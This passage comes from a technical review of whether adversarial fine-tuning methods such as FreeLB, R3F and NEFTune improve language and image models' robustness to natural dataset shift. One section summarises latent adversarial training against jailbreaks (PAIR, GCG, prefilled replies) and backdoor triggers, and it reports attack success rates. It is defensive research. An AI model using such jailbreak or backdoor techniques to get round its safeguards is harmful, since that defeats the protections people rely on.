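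To see why such overlap produces a line, consider models with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy, each of which gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The middle model gets an extra 10% of the images right, and the strongest gets a further 10% right. If a shift changes both groups' shares of the test set by the same factor, the middle model's accuracy stays exactly halfway between the other two. If each group's share can change by up to 20%, one might grow to 12% of the test set while the other shrinks to 8%, which would put the middle model 2 percentage points off the line through the other two.

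Mania and Sra's argument needs a moderate shift as well as similar models, since the overlap alone doesn't guarantee a line. In one of their examples, the first group grows to 40% of the test set and the second disappears. The accuracies become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line.

A fine-tuning method that departs from the trend would therefore probably have to succeed on examples that more accurate ordinary models get wrong. Researchers could check whether FreeLB does this by comparing its answers with an ordinary model's question by question, since average scores wouldn't show it. The theory is too loose to answer the question alone. Given the difference that Mania and Sra measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, their bound for the three models above still allows a deviation of 5.5 points, several times the gains in dispute.

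### Where the trend weakens or reverses

Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, used to test tumour detection. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. The spread persisted when they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten copies of a network, pre-trained from different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each on the same dataset for one to ten passes. For nearly every copy, further training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern disappeared when they plotted all the copies together using only the models trained for ten passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it. They also found inverse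 correlations, to some extent, in four of five other datasets.

The cause is a feature that predicts the correct label in one data source and the wrong label in another. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from the research institute Stanford HAI, gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. A model that relies more on the background becomes more accurate on such photographs and less accurate on photographs of camels in meadows.

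In language tasks, OOD accuracy can rise or fall as ID accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues found that higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in other researchers' published results on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the kind of task that MNLI tests. Shortcuts that work on the training data fail on those benchmarks' OOD sets. Their own question answering experiments used milder shifts and showed a positive correlation. The positive trend in Awadalla and colleagues' study may therefore not hold for other tasks. Where the correlation is negative, anyone who tunes FreeLB by its ID score will tend to reject the settings that work best on shifted data.

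Mislabelled training data can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on a version of the FMoW satellite images in which the region was misleadingly correlated with the label, and they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that fitted every corrupted label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The correlation was positive for models trained without the corruption, and weaker but still positive for those that did not fit all the corrupted labels. A model has to use features that are irrelevant to the task to memorise a wrong label, and these features may change in data from a new source. In the paper's simulations, more data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong.

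Regularised fine-tuning could therefore plausibly produce a positive ρ, because a smoothness penalty that kept a model from memorising errors in its training data could improve OOD accuracy more than ID accuracy. But the corruption in the satellite experiment was extreme, and a model trained on SQuAD for two epochs is unlikely to fit every wrong answer in it.

### What effective robustness can get wrong

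Miller and colleagues point out that a model can score above the trend simply by guessing at random some of the time. The invented starting model from earlier has 90% ID and 76.1% OOD accuracy. If the task has two equally common classes and the model guesses at random half the time, its accuracies fall to 70% and 63%. The invented trend predicts 52% OOD accuracy for a model with 70% ID accuracy, so the model now has an effective robustness of +11 points, although its τ is −13.

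Comparing models with different training data creates a more serious problem. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when the ID test set was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was made from YFCC. In each case, the models that had not trained on the ID source scored lower on the ID test set, so the line relating ID accuracy to shifted accuracy underestimated how well they would do on shifted data.

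Shi and colleagues' remedy predicts OOD accuracy from two ID scores, x and y, using a plane instead of a line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

One study measured effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what in-distribution (ID) accuracy predicts, for models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both. On another CIFAR-like test set, the ImageNet models averaged 3.9 points of effective robustness when the prediction used only CIFAR-10 accuracy, but 0.6 points when it used accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

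This criticism hardly affects a comparison between FreeLB and ordinary fine-tuning, since both models train on the same data. But it weakens some of the supporting evidence in the question answering study. The models well above the trend in that study were mainly ones given few or no SQuAD examples, so SQuAD isn't really an in-distribution test set for them. Part of their apparent robustness may come from that mismatch, which makes them less convincing evidence that the study could detect a robust fine-tuning method.

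### Whether a benchmark with a trend can detect robustness

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), argues that popular out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets show a positive trend between in-distribution and OOD accuracy because they lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses shortcuts. Removing harmful shortcuts would not raise a model's accuracy on such a test set. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* also concludes, from theory, that benchmarks that reverse non-causal correlations do not show a strong positive trend.

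A test set may also contain such shifts even when its average accuracy doesn't reveal them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches a test set for coherent groups of examples on which the trend fails. On widely used benchmarks, they found groups, sometimes making up more than half of the OOD set, in which higher ID accuracy predicts lower OOD accuracy.

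These findings narrow the conclusion from the question answering study but do not overturn it. If shortcuts rarely cause errors on its 15 datasets, R3F and FreeLB could still reduce models' reliance on them. But users work with text like product reviews and medical articles, and a method that has no effect there has failed at an ordinary use. A search like OODSelect on the same 15 datasets would be useful, provided that researchers chose the questions with one group of models and tested the methods on another. Otherwise they might only be selecting questions that the ordinary models got wrong by chance.

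### How large a gain would stand out

In Shi and colleagues' results, 21 CIFAR-10 models scattered around the trend line with a standard deviation in effective robustness of 0.9 points on one shifted test set and 0.7 on another. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ordinary models stay within 1 point of the trend on shifts of this kind. No such figure is available for the average over the 15 question answering datasets, where the scatter could be larger.

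Yi and colleagues' model gained 1.4 points on IMDb with unchanged in-distribution accuracy. The standard deviation is 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the gain is 1.5 to 2 standard deviations, which is suggestive for a single model but not conclusive. A single model would need to gain about 2 points to stand out clearly, and more on a dataset like Camelyon17.

The paired comparison suggested earlier for the question answering models would cancel the part of this scatter that both members of a pair share. Each pair would start from the same pre-trained model and share the fine-tuning data, data order and initial output layer. One member, f, would have ordinary fine-tuning, and the other, f′, would have FreeLB or R3F. The difference in their effective robustness is

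D = [ acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f) ] − [ β(acc₁(f′)) − β(acc₁(f)) ]

The first bracket is τ, and the second is the gain that the trend predicts. For example, if FreeLB added 0.3 points on SQuAD and 1.5 on the Amazon reviews, the slope of 1.36 from the original study of those reviews would predict a gain of 0.4, and D would be about 1.1. D would be 1.2 with a slope of 1.0, and 1.0 with a slope of 1.7. When the ID scores are close, the exact line has little effect on D, so much of the dispute over how to fit it matters less.

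Researchers would then repeat the comparison with new seeds. If effective robustness has standard deviation s across runs and correlation r within pairs, the standard deviation of D is s · √(2(1 − r)), which is 1 point when s is 1 point and r is 0.5. The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain with a paired t-test at the 5% level.

| True average of D | Standard deviation of D: 1 point | Standard deviation of D: 2 points |
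|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 34 pairs | 128 pairs |
| 1 point | 10 pairs | 34 pairs |
| 2 points | 5 pairs | 10 pairs |

So a dozen pairs would be a reasonable test of gains like those of Yi and colleagues, unless the runs vary a great deal. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT models trained with different seeds had similar scores on MNLI but widely different scores on a test set designed to expose shortcuts. The standard deviation therefore has to come from the dataset in question.

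The models in each pair should also share every setting that isn't part of the method. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that weight decay alone moved fine-tuned models to a different trend, and Awadalla and colleagues' R3F models had a weight decay of 0.01. The learning rate matters too. According to *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), pre-trained image models lose effective robustness as fine-tuning proceeds. FreeLB's low learning rate in the question answering study may have kept its models at an earlier stage of fine-tuning. That would have favoured FreeLB, but its models still showed no visible advantage.

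Experience with other robustness methods supports this strictness. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested algorithms designed for unfamiliar data sources on seven image datasets under the same conditions, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched the state of the art. They also consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings, so a paired study of FreeLB should fix that rule before anyone looks at the OOD scores. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes many earlier gains in the field to inconsistent evaluation, and standardises settings and model selection for nine newer methods.

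More seeds reduce only the uncertainty that comes from training. If two models differ in correctness on 8% of questions, the 95% margin for the difference in their accuracy is about 0.6 points on a test set of 10,000 questions and 2.1 points on one of 674, the size of RACE. Retraining the models and testing them on the same questions leaves most of that margin in place. A claim about new sources in general also needs test data from many sources, since a hundred pairs of models tested on Amazon reviews would provide evidence only about Amazon reviews.

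## Results on other language tasks and larger language models

Awadalla and colleagues tested their 350 models only on question answering, with SQuAD as the only ID dataset. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested FreeLB on question answering and four other tasks: sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference (the task of MNLI) and named entity recognition. In named entity recognition, a model marks the names of people, places, organisations and the like in a text. Their benchmark, BOSS, has one dataset for training and ID testing and three OOD datasets for each task.

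### FreeLB on the five tasks of BOSS

Yuan and colleagues think many earlier studies used shifts that were too mild. They chose large, varied training sets, then looked for test sets from other sources that greatly lowered an ordinary model's score. They left out Miller and colleagues' newspaper, Reddit and Amazon questions because a model trained on SQuAD still scored 89.0 F1 on them. They also left out MNLI's unfamiliar genres, which they considered too similar to the familiar ones.

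They compared ordinary fine-tuning with FreeLB and four other methods, but did not test R3F or SMART. The table gives the score with ordinary fine-tuning, then with FreeLB. The scores are F1 for named entity recognition and question answering, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | ID test set | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews: 90.9 → 91.4 | Dynasent: 47.4 → 47.9; SemEval: 49.9 → 47.9; SST: 75.2 → 76.7 |
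| Toxic comments | Civil Comments: 87.2 → 85.6 | AdvCivil: 57.5 → 63.6; Implicit Hate: 63.8 → 62.2; ToxiGen: 68.8 → 68.0 |
| Inference | MNLI: 89.4 → 89.8 | ANLI: 36.2 → 36.1; ContractNLI: 37.1 → 40.9; WANLI: 63.3 → 63.6 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD: 79.9 → 80.1 | CoNLL: 69.1 → 66.7; E-NER: 48.0 → 50.8; WNUT: 45.5 → 47.8 |
| Question answering | SQuAD: 93.1 → 93.5 | AdvQA: 51.2 → 51.1; NewsQA: 63.8 → 65.0; SearchQA: 37.5 → 39.6 |

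FreeLB raised scores on four of the five ID test sets and nine of the 15 OOD ones, and it raised the OOD average by 0.9 points. Yuan and colleagues call it the most effective of the five methods, but conclude that none improves significantly on ordinary fine-tuning. Label smoothing, which trains a model to assign slightly less than full probability to the right label, lowered the OOD average by 0.2 points. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly, lowered it by 0.4.

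Six of the OOD sets are not clear cases of natural shift. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil, where FreeLB had its largest gain, by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments, so its shift is synthetic. ANLI, AdvQA and part of Dynasent contain examples that people wrote to fool a model, while ToxiGen and WANLI contain machine-generated text. On the remaining nine sets, FreeLB raised six scores and lowered three, and the average change was again +0.9. The changes range from −2.4 to +3.9, and the standard error of their average is about 0.8 points, so an average gain of zero is still plausible. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because test sets for the same task share one fine-tuned model.

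The biggest gain among those nine, on ContractNLI, is also the hardest to interpret. The premises in this set are legal contracts averaging about 1,700 words, compared with 20 in MNLI. Two models not fine-tuned on MNLI both scored exactly 46.29%, presumably by giving the same answer every time. Ordinary fine-tuning (37.1%) and FreeLB (40.9%) both scored lower. EDA, which makes extra training examples through small random edits, reached 46.3% even though its MNLI accuracy fell to 65.6%. A higher score on ContractNLI is therefore poor evidence of better inference. Without this set, FreeLB's average gain on the natural sets is 0.5 points.

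Yuan and colleagues report one score per condition, with no spread over repeated runs, but an inconsistency in the paper gives some idea of the noise. They list the ordinary toxicity model twice, and the numbers differ, presumably because they come from different runs:

| Test set | Ordinary, first listing | Ordinary, second listing | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (ID) | 87.2% | 88.6% | 85.6% |
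| AdvCivil | 57.5% | 50.7% | 63.6% |
| Implicit Hate | 63.8% | 62.3% | 62.2% |
| ToxiGen | 68.8% | 65.7% | 68.0% |

FreeLB loses 0.9 points on ToxiGen against the first listing but gains 2.2 against the second. The two ordinary models also differ by 6.8 points on AdvCivil, which is more than FreeLB gains there over the first. The size of the models is also unclear. The main text gives the base versions of T5 and DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT, used for named entities), while the appendix attributes the same baseline scores to the large versions.

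All these changes are measures of relative robustness, τ. Yuan and colleagues also studied how OOD performance varies with ID performance by changing the model size, training length, number of examples and number of trainable parameters, but they did not measure FreeLB's distance from the resulting trends. They found straight, rising lines for sentiment, named entities and two of the toxicity sets. For question answering, OOD scores rise slowly at first and much faster once the model is good at SQuAD. For natural language inference, OOD accuracy falls and then rises as ID accuracy increases. Fitting a single straight line, as Awadalla and colleagues did, would therefore give the wrong expected OOD performance for many of these models.

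On AdvCivil, higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. This could explain FreeLB's best result, since its accuracy on Civil Comments fell by 1.5 points. A straight line through the two ordinary toxicity models predicts 64.5% on AdvCivil for a model with FreeLB's ID accuracy, and FreeLB scored 63.6%. A trend based on two models is very crude, but it provides no evidence that FreeLB has effective robustness here.

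Question answering offers a better candidate for a robustness gain. FreeLB added 0.4 points on SQuAD and 2.1 on SearchQA, and general improvement doesn't easily account for the second gain. Awadalla and colleagues found that SearchQA scores rise only slightly as SQuAD scores improve, and in BOSS the 3-billion-parameter T5 did better than the smaller model on SQuAD but 2.7 points worse on SearchQA. However, label smoothing lowered the SearchQA score by 3.0 points, so a change of two points in one run could be chance. The gain is also compatible with the earlier null result, because improvements of 2.1 points on SearchQA and 1.3 on NewsQA would raise Awadalla and colleagues' average by only 0.2.

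Changing the model had far larger effects than changing the fine-tuning method. Yuan and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, a large OpenAI model, with a few examples from each training set instead of fine-tuning it. It scored 77.2% on Dynasent and 64.1 F1 on SearchQA, about 30 and 27 points above the small fine-tuned models, but it scored 13 points below them on NewsQA and 21 points below them on MNLI. Yuan and colleagues caution that nobody knows which of these datasets are OOD for a model whose pre-training text may have included them.

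### Training on questions written to fool a model

Unlike adversarial fine-tuning, adversarial data collection changes the training examples themselves. As with ANLI, people write new examples while a model answers them, and they aim for ones it gets wrong.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this method by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT-large, another tried to fool ELECTRA-large (a similar encoder), and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All groups wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 passages, which were the openings of Wikipedia articles. Base pay was the same, but workers in the adversarial groups earned a 15-cent bonus for each question the model got wrong.

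For each passage where at least one question had fooled BERT, the researchers counted the questions that had done so. They then built three training sets with that number of questions per passage: those that fooled BERT, a random choice from the same adversarial group, and a random choice from the standard group. Each set had about 11,300 questions. Because assignment was random, only chance or the way the questions were collected could cause a difference between the adversarial and standard sets.

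The table gives average F1 scores for RoBERTa-large, calculated from the ten-run means that Kaushik and colleagues report. The adversarial test sets are three earlier collections of questions written to fool a model. The 12 other datasets come from MRQA, which also supplied 11 of the datasets in Awadalla and colleagues' study. For the last column, Kaushik and colleagues added 23,100 existing questions to the training data.

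| Training questions | 3 adversarial test sets | 12 other datasets | 12 other datasets, with existing questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 45.5 | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Random choice from the adversarial group | 46.2 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Standard | 36.8 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores on adversarial test sets by about nine points but lowered the average on the other datasets. The questions that had fooled BERT gave the worst results under natural shift. RoBERTa-large scored 59.1 on the 12 datasets when trained on the existing questions alone. Adding 11,300 of the questions that had fooled BERT lowered this score, while adding the same number of standard questions raised it. BERT-large showed the same pattern, and standard questions gave it significantly better results on nine of the 12 datasets.

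This is probably because the bonus changed what people asked. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers trying to fool it wrote fewer of them. In the development data, 50 of the fooling questions began with "when", compared with 148 in the standard set. The adversarial samples also contained more questions that require numerical reasoning. This helped on DROP, where RoBERTa-large scored 51.2 F1 when trained on a random sample of adversarial questions and 38.9 when trained on standard ones. However, DROP's creators had also collected its questions adversarially.

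These results don't show what FreeLB does, because perturbing embeddings doesn't change the mix of questions in the training data. They do show, in a better-controlled experiment than any on FreeLB, that training can improve performance on adversarial tests while harming it under natural shift. A model that scores well on ANLI or AdvQA therefore still needs to be tested on text from another source.

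### NEFTune: noise during instruction tuning

Developers often fine-tune large generative models on pairs of instructions and good responses, a step known as instruction tuning. NEFTune adds random noise to the instruction's embeddings during this step. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, draw every noise entry uniformly from −1 to 1 and multiply the whole noise vector by

α / √(L · d)

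where L is the number of tokens (words or word pieces) in the text, d is the number of entries in each embedding and α sets the strength. The model then trains with the ordinary loss on the noisy embeddings.

Jain and colleagues took the scaling rule for NEFTune's noise from FreeLB. The noise has the same form as FreeLB's random starting perturbation, with α in place of ε, so its length is about α/√3. NEFTune is in effect FreeLB with one pass and no gradient ascent step. It also resembles the plain-noise baseline that mostly beat R3F in Razdaibiedina and colleagues' comparison.

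NEFTune's noise is much larger than R3F's. With α = 5, one of the values tested, and a 500-token text with 4,096 embedding entries per token, the noise in each entry is at most 5 / √2,048,000, or about 0.0035. R3F's noise was about 0.00001, small enough for 16-bit rounding to erase much of it. NEFTune is therefore the better test of embedding noise itself.

The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The score is the share of comparisons that the new model wins. For LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, Jain and colleagues report these results:

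| Instruction-tuning data | Ordinary | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% |
| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% |

The 35-point gain with Alpaca data is much larger than the other three, which are between 7 and 10 points. Gains were also smaller with QLoRA, which compresses the pre-trained model and trains only small additions to it. With QLoRA and ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate after training on Alpaca rose from 26.7% to between 28.6% and 31.4%, depending on α.

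AlpacaEval involves a change of source, since its instructions come from several collections other than the training data. But its win rate measures how much a judge likes a response, and NEFTune makes responses longer, which human and machine judges both tend to prefer. Jain and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the gains. Even if they are right, judges may prefer the responses for being more fluent or detailed, which doesn't show that the model answers more correctly on unfamiliar text.

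Jain and colleagues found that NEFTune's added noise made little difference to scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and MMLU (a large collection of exam questions). They present this as good news because the models became better at conversation without losing knowledge. For dataset shift it is a null result, although these benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to do the same task on data from a new source.

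Their analysis of overfitting comes closer to that question. After training on Alpaca, the NEFTune model had a clearly higher loss on its training data than the ordinary model and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct. It also copied the wording of the training responses less. The result fits the argument that smoothness reduces overfitting. However, Evol-Instruct was made by having ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions into more complex ones, so a slightly lower loss on it is little evidence of how the model would perform on text that other people wrote for other purposes.

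### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, instead of the embeddings. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into f, which turns the text into activations, and g, which turns activations into output. In the untargeted version, the adversary looks for a bounded perturbation δ that makes the correct response y less likely, much as in FreeLB.

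Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version. The adversary has a specific bad response ỹ, such as instructions for something dangerous, and looks for the perturbation that makes it most likely:

δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

The model then learns to give the good response y, such as a refusal, despite this perturbation:

min over θ of L( g(f(x) + δ*), y )

They found δ* with projected gradient descent and perturbed only the prompt's activations. For the tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer, they perturbed four layers at once. They also trained on harmless conversations, or penalised changes in the model's output on them, to protect its ordinary behaviour.

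The table shows some of the results for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and uses no perturbations. The last column shows refusal training with adversarial perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden activations, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The trained models' scores are averages over three seeds.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial perturbations |
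|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks that rewrite the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of attacks that supply the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of attacks that add an optimised string (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Resistance to attack improved clearly, and accuracy on exam questions fell by 2.6 points. The other experiments deal with backdoors, where a hidden trigger in the prompt sets off bad behaviour, and with removing unwanted knowledge. MMLU and the other general benchmarks are used to check for side effects. They don't measure how a model that learned a task on data from one source performs on data from another, and their results don't suggest that the perturbations have a general benefit.

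Resistance to attack may not carry over to natural shift, since it doesn't always carry over to other attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier cases in which adversarial training failed on problems other than the attacks used in training, including one where it strengthened a backdoor. They report that their own method improves resistance to unseen attacks, but those attacks still target the same behaviour as the training. Product reviews are hard for a SQuAD model even though nobody wrote them to make it fail.

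### Whether adversarial and OOD robustness go together

The results on jailbreaks would be indirect evidence about natural shift if models that resist attacks also tended to do well on unfamiliar data. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, looked for this correlation in Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mixtral (about 45 billion). They tested each model on its own, then with two methods that leave its parameters unchanged. The first, a defence against attacks, has the model inspect and clean up its input before answering. The second has it rewrite unfamiliar text in the style of familiar examples.

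The adversarial benchmarks contained misspellings, synonyms and rephrased prompts. The OOD data were product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and medical diagnosis cases from DDXPlus. There was no clear correlation for the smaller Llama, a negative one for the larger Llama and a positive one for Mixtral.

I would not read a trend with model size into this, because three models can't support one.

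Each model also ran under only three conditions, and the OOD samples were small, with 300 reviews and 100 medical cases. With 100 cases, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 10 points. The defence against attacks was also unreliable. On one adversarial benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 61.5% for the smaller Llama and from 77.4% to 58.3% for the larger, and raised it only for Mixtral, from 80.2% to 85.5%. Yang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the two kinds of robustness transfer to each other only to a limited extent. However, their methods change the prompt or the input, so the correlations may not hold for methods that change the training.

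Surveys also treat adversarial robustness and OOD generalisation as separate. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish adversarial examples, natural changes of domain, and data designed to expose shortcuts. They cite Yi and colleagues as evidence that a method for one type can help with another, but also cite work in which such methods made performance worse. For example, removing training examples that a model could solve by shortcuts often lowers ID performance and can lower OOD performance too. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) list resistance to attack and OOD generalisation as different dimensions, and warn that progress on one can support or undermine the other.

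The direct tests of FreeLB and R3F by Yi, Awadalla, Yuan and their colleagues date from 2021 to 2023 and used much smaller models. Their results may not carry over to the large models of 2025 and 2026, which have seen far more varied text in pre-training and may have less to gain. The experiments on NEFTune and latent adversarial training did not measure robustness to natural dataset shift. A direct test on a large generative model could apply the paired comparison used for FreeLB and R3F to either of these methods. It would need a task with fixed answers and data from several sources, such as sentiment classification.

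Choosing the test data would be harder than it was for BERT. Yuan and colleagues point out that the only shift anyone can confirm for a large language model is a shift in time, which requires test data published after the model's pre-training text was collected. Leaked test data would not favour either version in a paired comparison from the start, because both would share the same pre-training, but it could hide a real difference between the fine-tuning methods. If the model had memorised many of the answers, both versions would score well on those questions.

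## Adversarial training and natural shift in image classification

Image classification offers much more evidence on natural shift than language does, because researchers have trained many image models adversarially and compared them with a baseline trend on photographs from new sources. The results don't carry over directly to language, where adversarial fine-tuning perturbs embeddings instead of pixels and tends to raise in-distribution (ID) performance rather than lower it.

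### Results on seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or training on specially altered copies of the images. The seven natural shifts were of three kinds:

- **New photographs.** ImageNetV2 is a reproduction of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows household objects against varied backgrounds and from unusual angles. Two more sets consist of single frames from the video collections ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
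- **Small changes between video frames.** Two sets test whether a model still classifies a frame correctly a moment earlier or later.
- **Photographs selected for difficulty.** ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50, a standard image network, had misclassified.

Adversarially trained models mostly had little or no effective robustness on the new photographs. The exception was the single frames from YTBB-Robust, where two adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were each 6.4 points above the trend. Most adversarially trained models were still less accurate on these frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on JPEG-compressed images, which involves no adversary, gave a similar effective robustness of 5.4 points and also raised accuracy on the frames by 6.3 points. The trend is noisier for these frames, partly because their categories don't match ImageNet's well.

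On ImageNet-A, robustness methods made little difference. Accuracy there stays close to chance for models weaker than ResNet-50. Above that level, it rises by at least 8 points for each extra point on ImageNet. A method that slightly improves a strong model's ImageNet accuracy can therefore produce a large gain on ImageNet-A without adding effective robustness.

Taori and colleagues also tested whether models that are robust to synthetic shifts tend to be more accurate under natural shifts than their accuracy on the original test set predicts. The table shows the correlations, excluding standard models.

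| New photographs | Robustness to noise, blur and similar corruption | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Resistance to adversarial attack barely predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and the correlations on the video frames are moderate at best. These correlations also don't show that training against a synthetic change causes gains in robustness to natural shift. Robustness to brightness changes and blur was among the better predictors, but models trained on those changes had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

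Adversarial training did better on one further test set, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A model that combined adversarial training with layers that filter noise from its internal features was 22.7 points above the trend, and its accuracy was 5.7 points higher than without the intervention. This meets both conditions for a useful robustness method, although the filtering layers may account for part of the gain.

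### Stability between video frames

For the video tests, people marked as many as 20 neighbouring frames that looked similar to each chosen frame. A model's ID score is its accuracy on the chosen frames. For the shifted score, a model is counted as wrong if it misclassifies the chosen frame or any of its similar neighbours. The shifted score therefore depends on each model's own worst frame, as in an adversarial attack limited to real images.

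| Average for adversarially trained models | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness, all models | +6.7 | +4.9 |
| Effective robustness, ResNet-50 only | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Relative robustness, ResNet-50 only | −8.5 | −0.7 |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the adversarially trained ResNet-50s are 8.5 points below the original ResNet-50 but 4.3 points above the trend. If the original lies on the trend, their lower accuracy on single frames predicts a fall of 12.8 points, and greater stability recovered about a third of that. Under the same assumption, greater stability recovered 3.9 of 4.6 points on YTBB-Robust.

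Adversarial training therefore makes predictions more stable between real video frames, but most people who want correct labels would do better with the ordinary network. Method C in the invented example shows the same pattern. FreeLB might avoid this problem because it rarely lowers ID accuracy much. A similar gain in stability could then raise accuracy under shift, if the shift consists of small changes like those between neighbouring frames.

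### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training may also make a model rely more on shortcuts. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, divide the input into core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which are only correlated with it. For a linear model with weights θ and normally distributed inputs, they show that the average worst-case squared error is

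(1 − 2/π) · σ² + ( √(2/π) · σ + ε · ‖θ‖\* )²

Here σ² is the ordinary squared error and ε is the limit on the perturbation. ‖θ‖\* is the length of the weight vector if ε limits the length of the whole perturbation, or the sum of the weights' absolute values if ε limits the change in each coordinate.

A made-up example shows why this can favour a spurious feature. The core feature x₁ has a standard deviation of 1, and the answer is x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The spurious feature x₂ is x₁ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table compares a model that uses only x₁ with one that uses both features equally, for ε = 0.5. In the last column, x₂ has the same spread as before but is no longer related to x₁.

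| Weights | Ordinary error | Worst case, length limit | Worst case, coordinate limit | Ordinary error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

With a length limit, the adversary does less damage to the second model because it has to spread the perturbation over two features. Adversarial training therefore selects that model, although its ordinary error is higher and it fails once the correlation breaks. With a coordinate limit, the adversary can perturb both features fully, so the second model loses this advantage. The advantage returns if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If x₂ is three times as large, for example, the model needs only a third of the weight on it, and its worst-case error under a coordinate limit falls to 0.21.

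FreeLB uses a length limit and SMART a coordinate limit, so on this theory FreeLB is at greater risk. But the risk also depends on the size of the perturbation. In the same example with ε = 0.05, the worst-case error under the length limit is lower for the model that uses only x₁ (0.020) than for the one that uses both (0.029). The theory also assumes that inputs divide neatly into core and spurious coordinates, and real text doesn't.

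Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models, covering ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both kinds of limit, and five perturbation sizes for each limit. They compared these models with ordinary versions of the two networks.

One test used images in which an object appears on a new background, taken from either another image of the same class or a random image. A model that relies on backgrounds loses more accuracy when they are random. Nine of the ten models trained with a length limit and five of the ten trained with a coordinate limit lost more accuracy this way than the ordinary networks. For the ResNet-50 with a length limit of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

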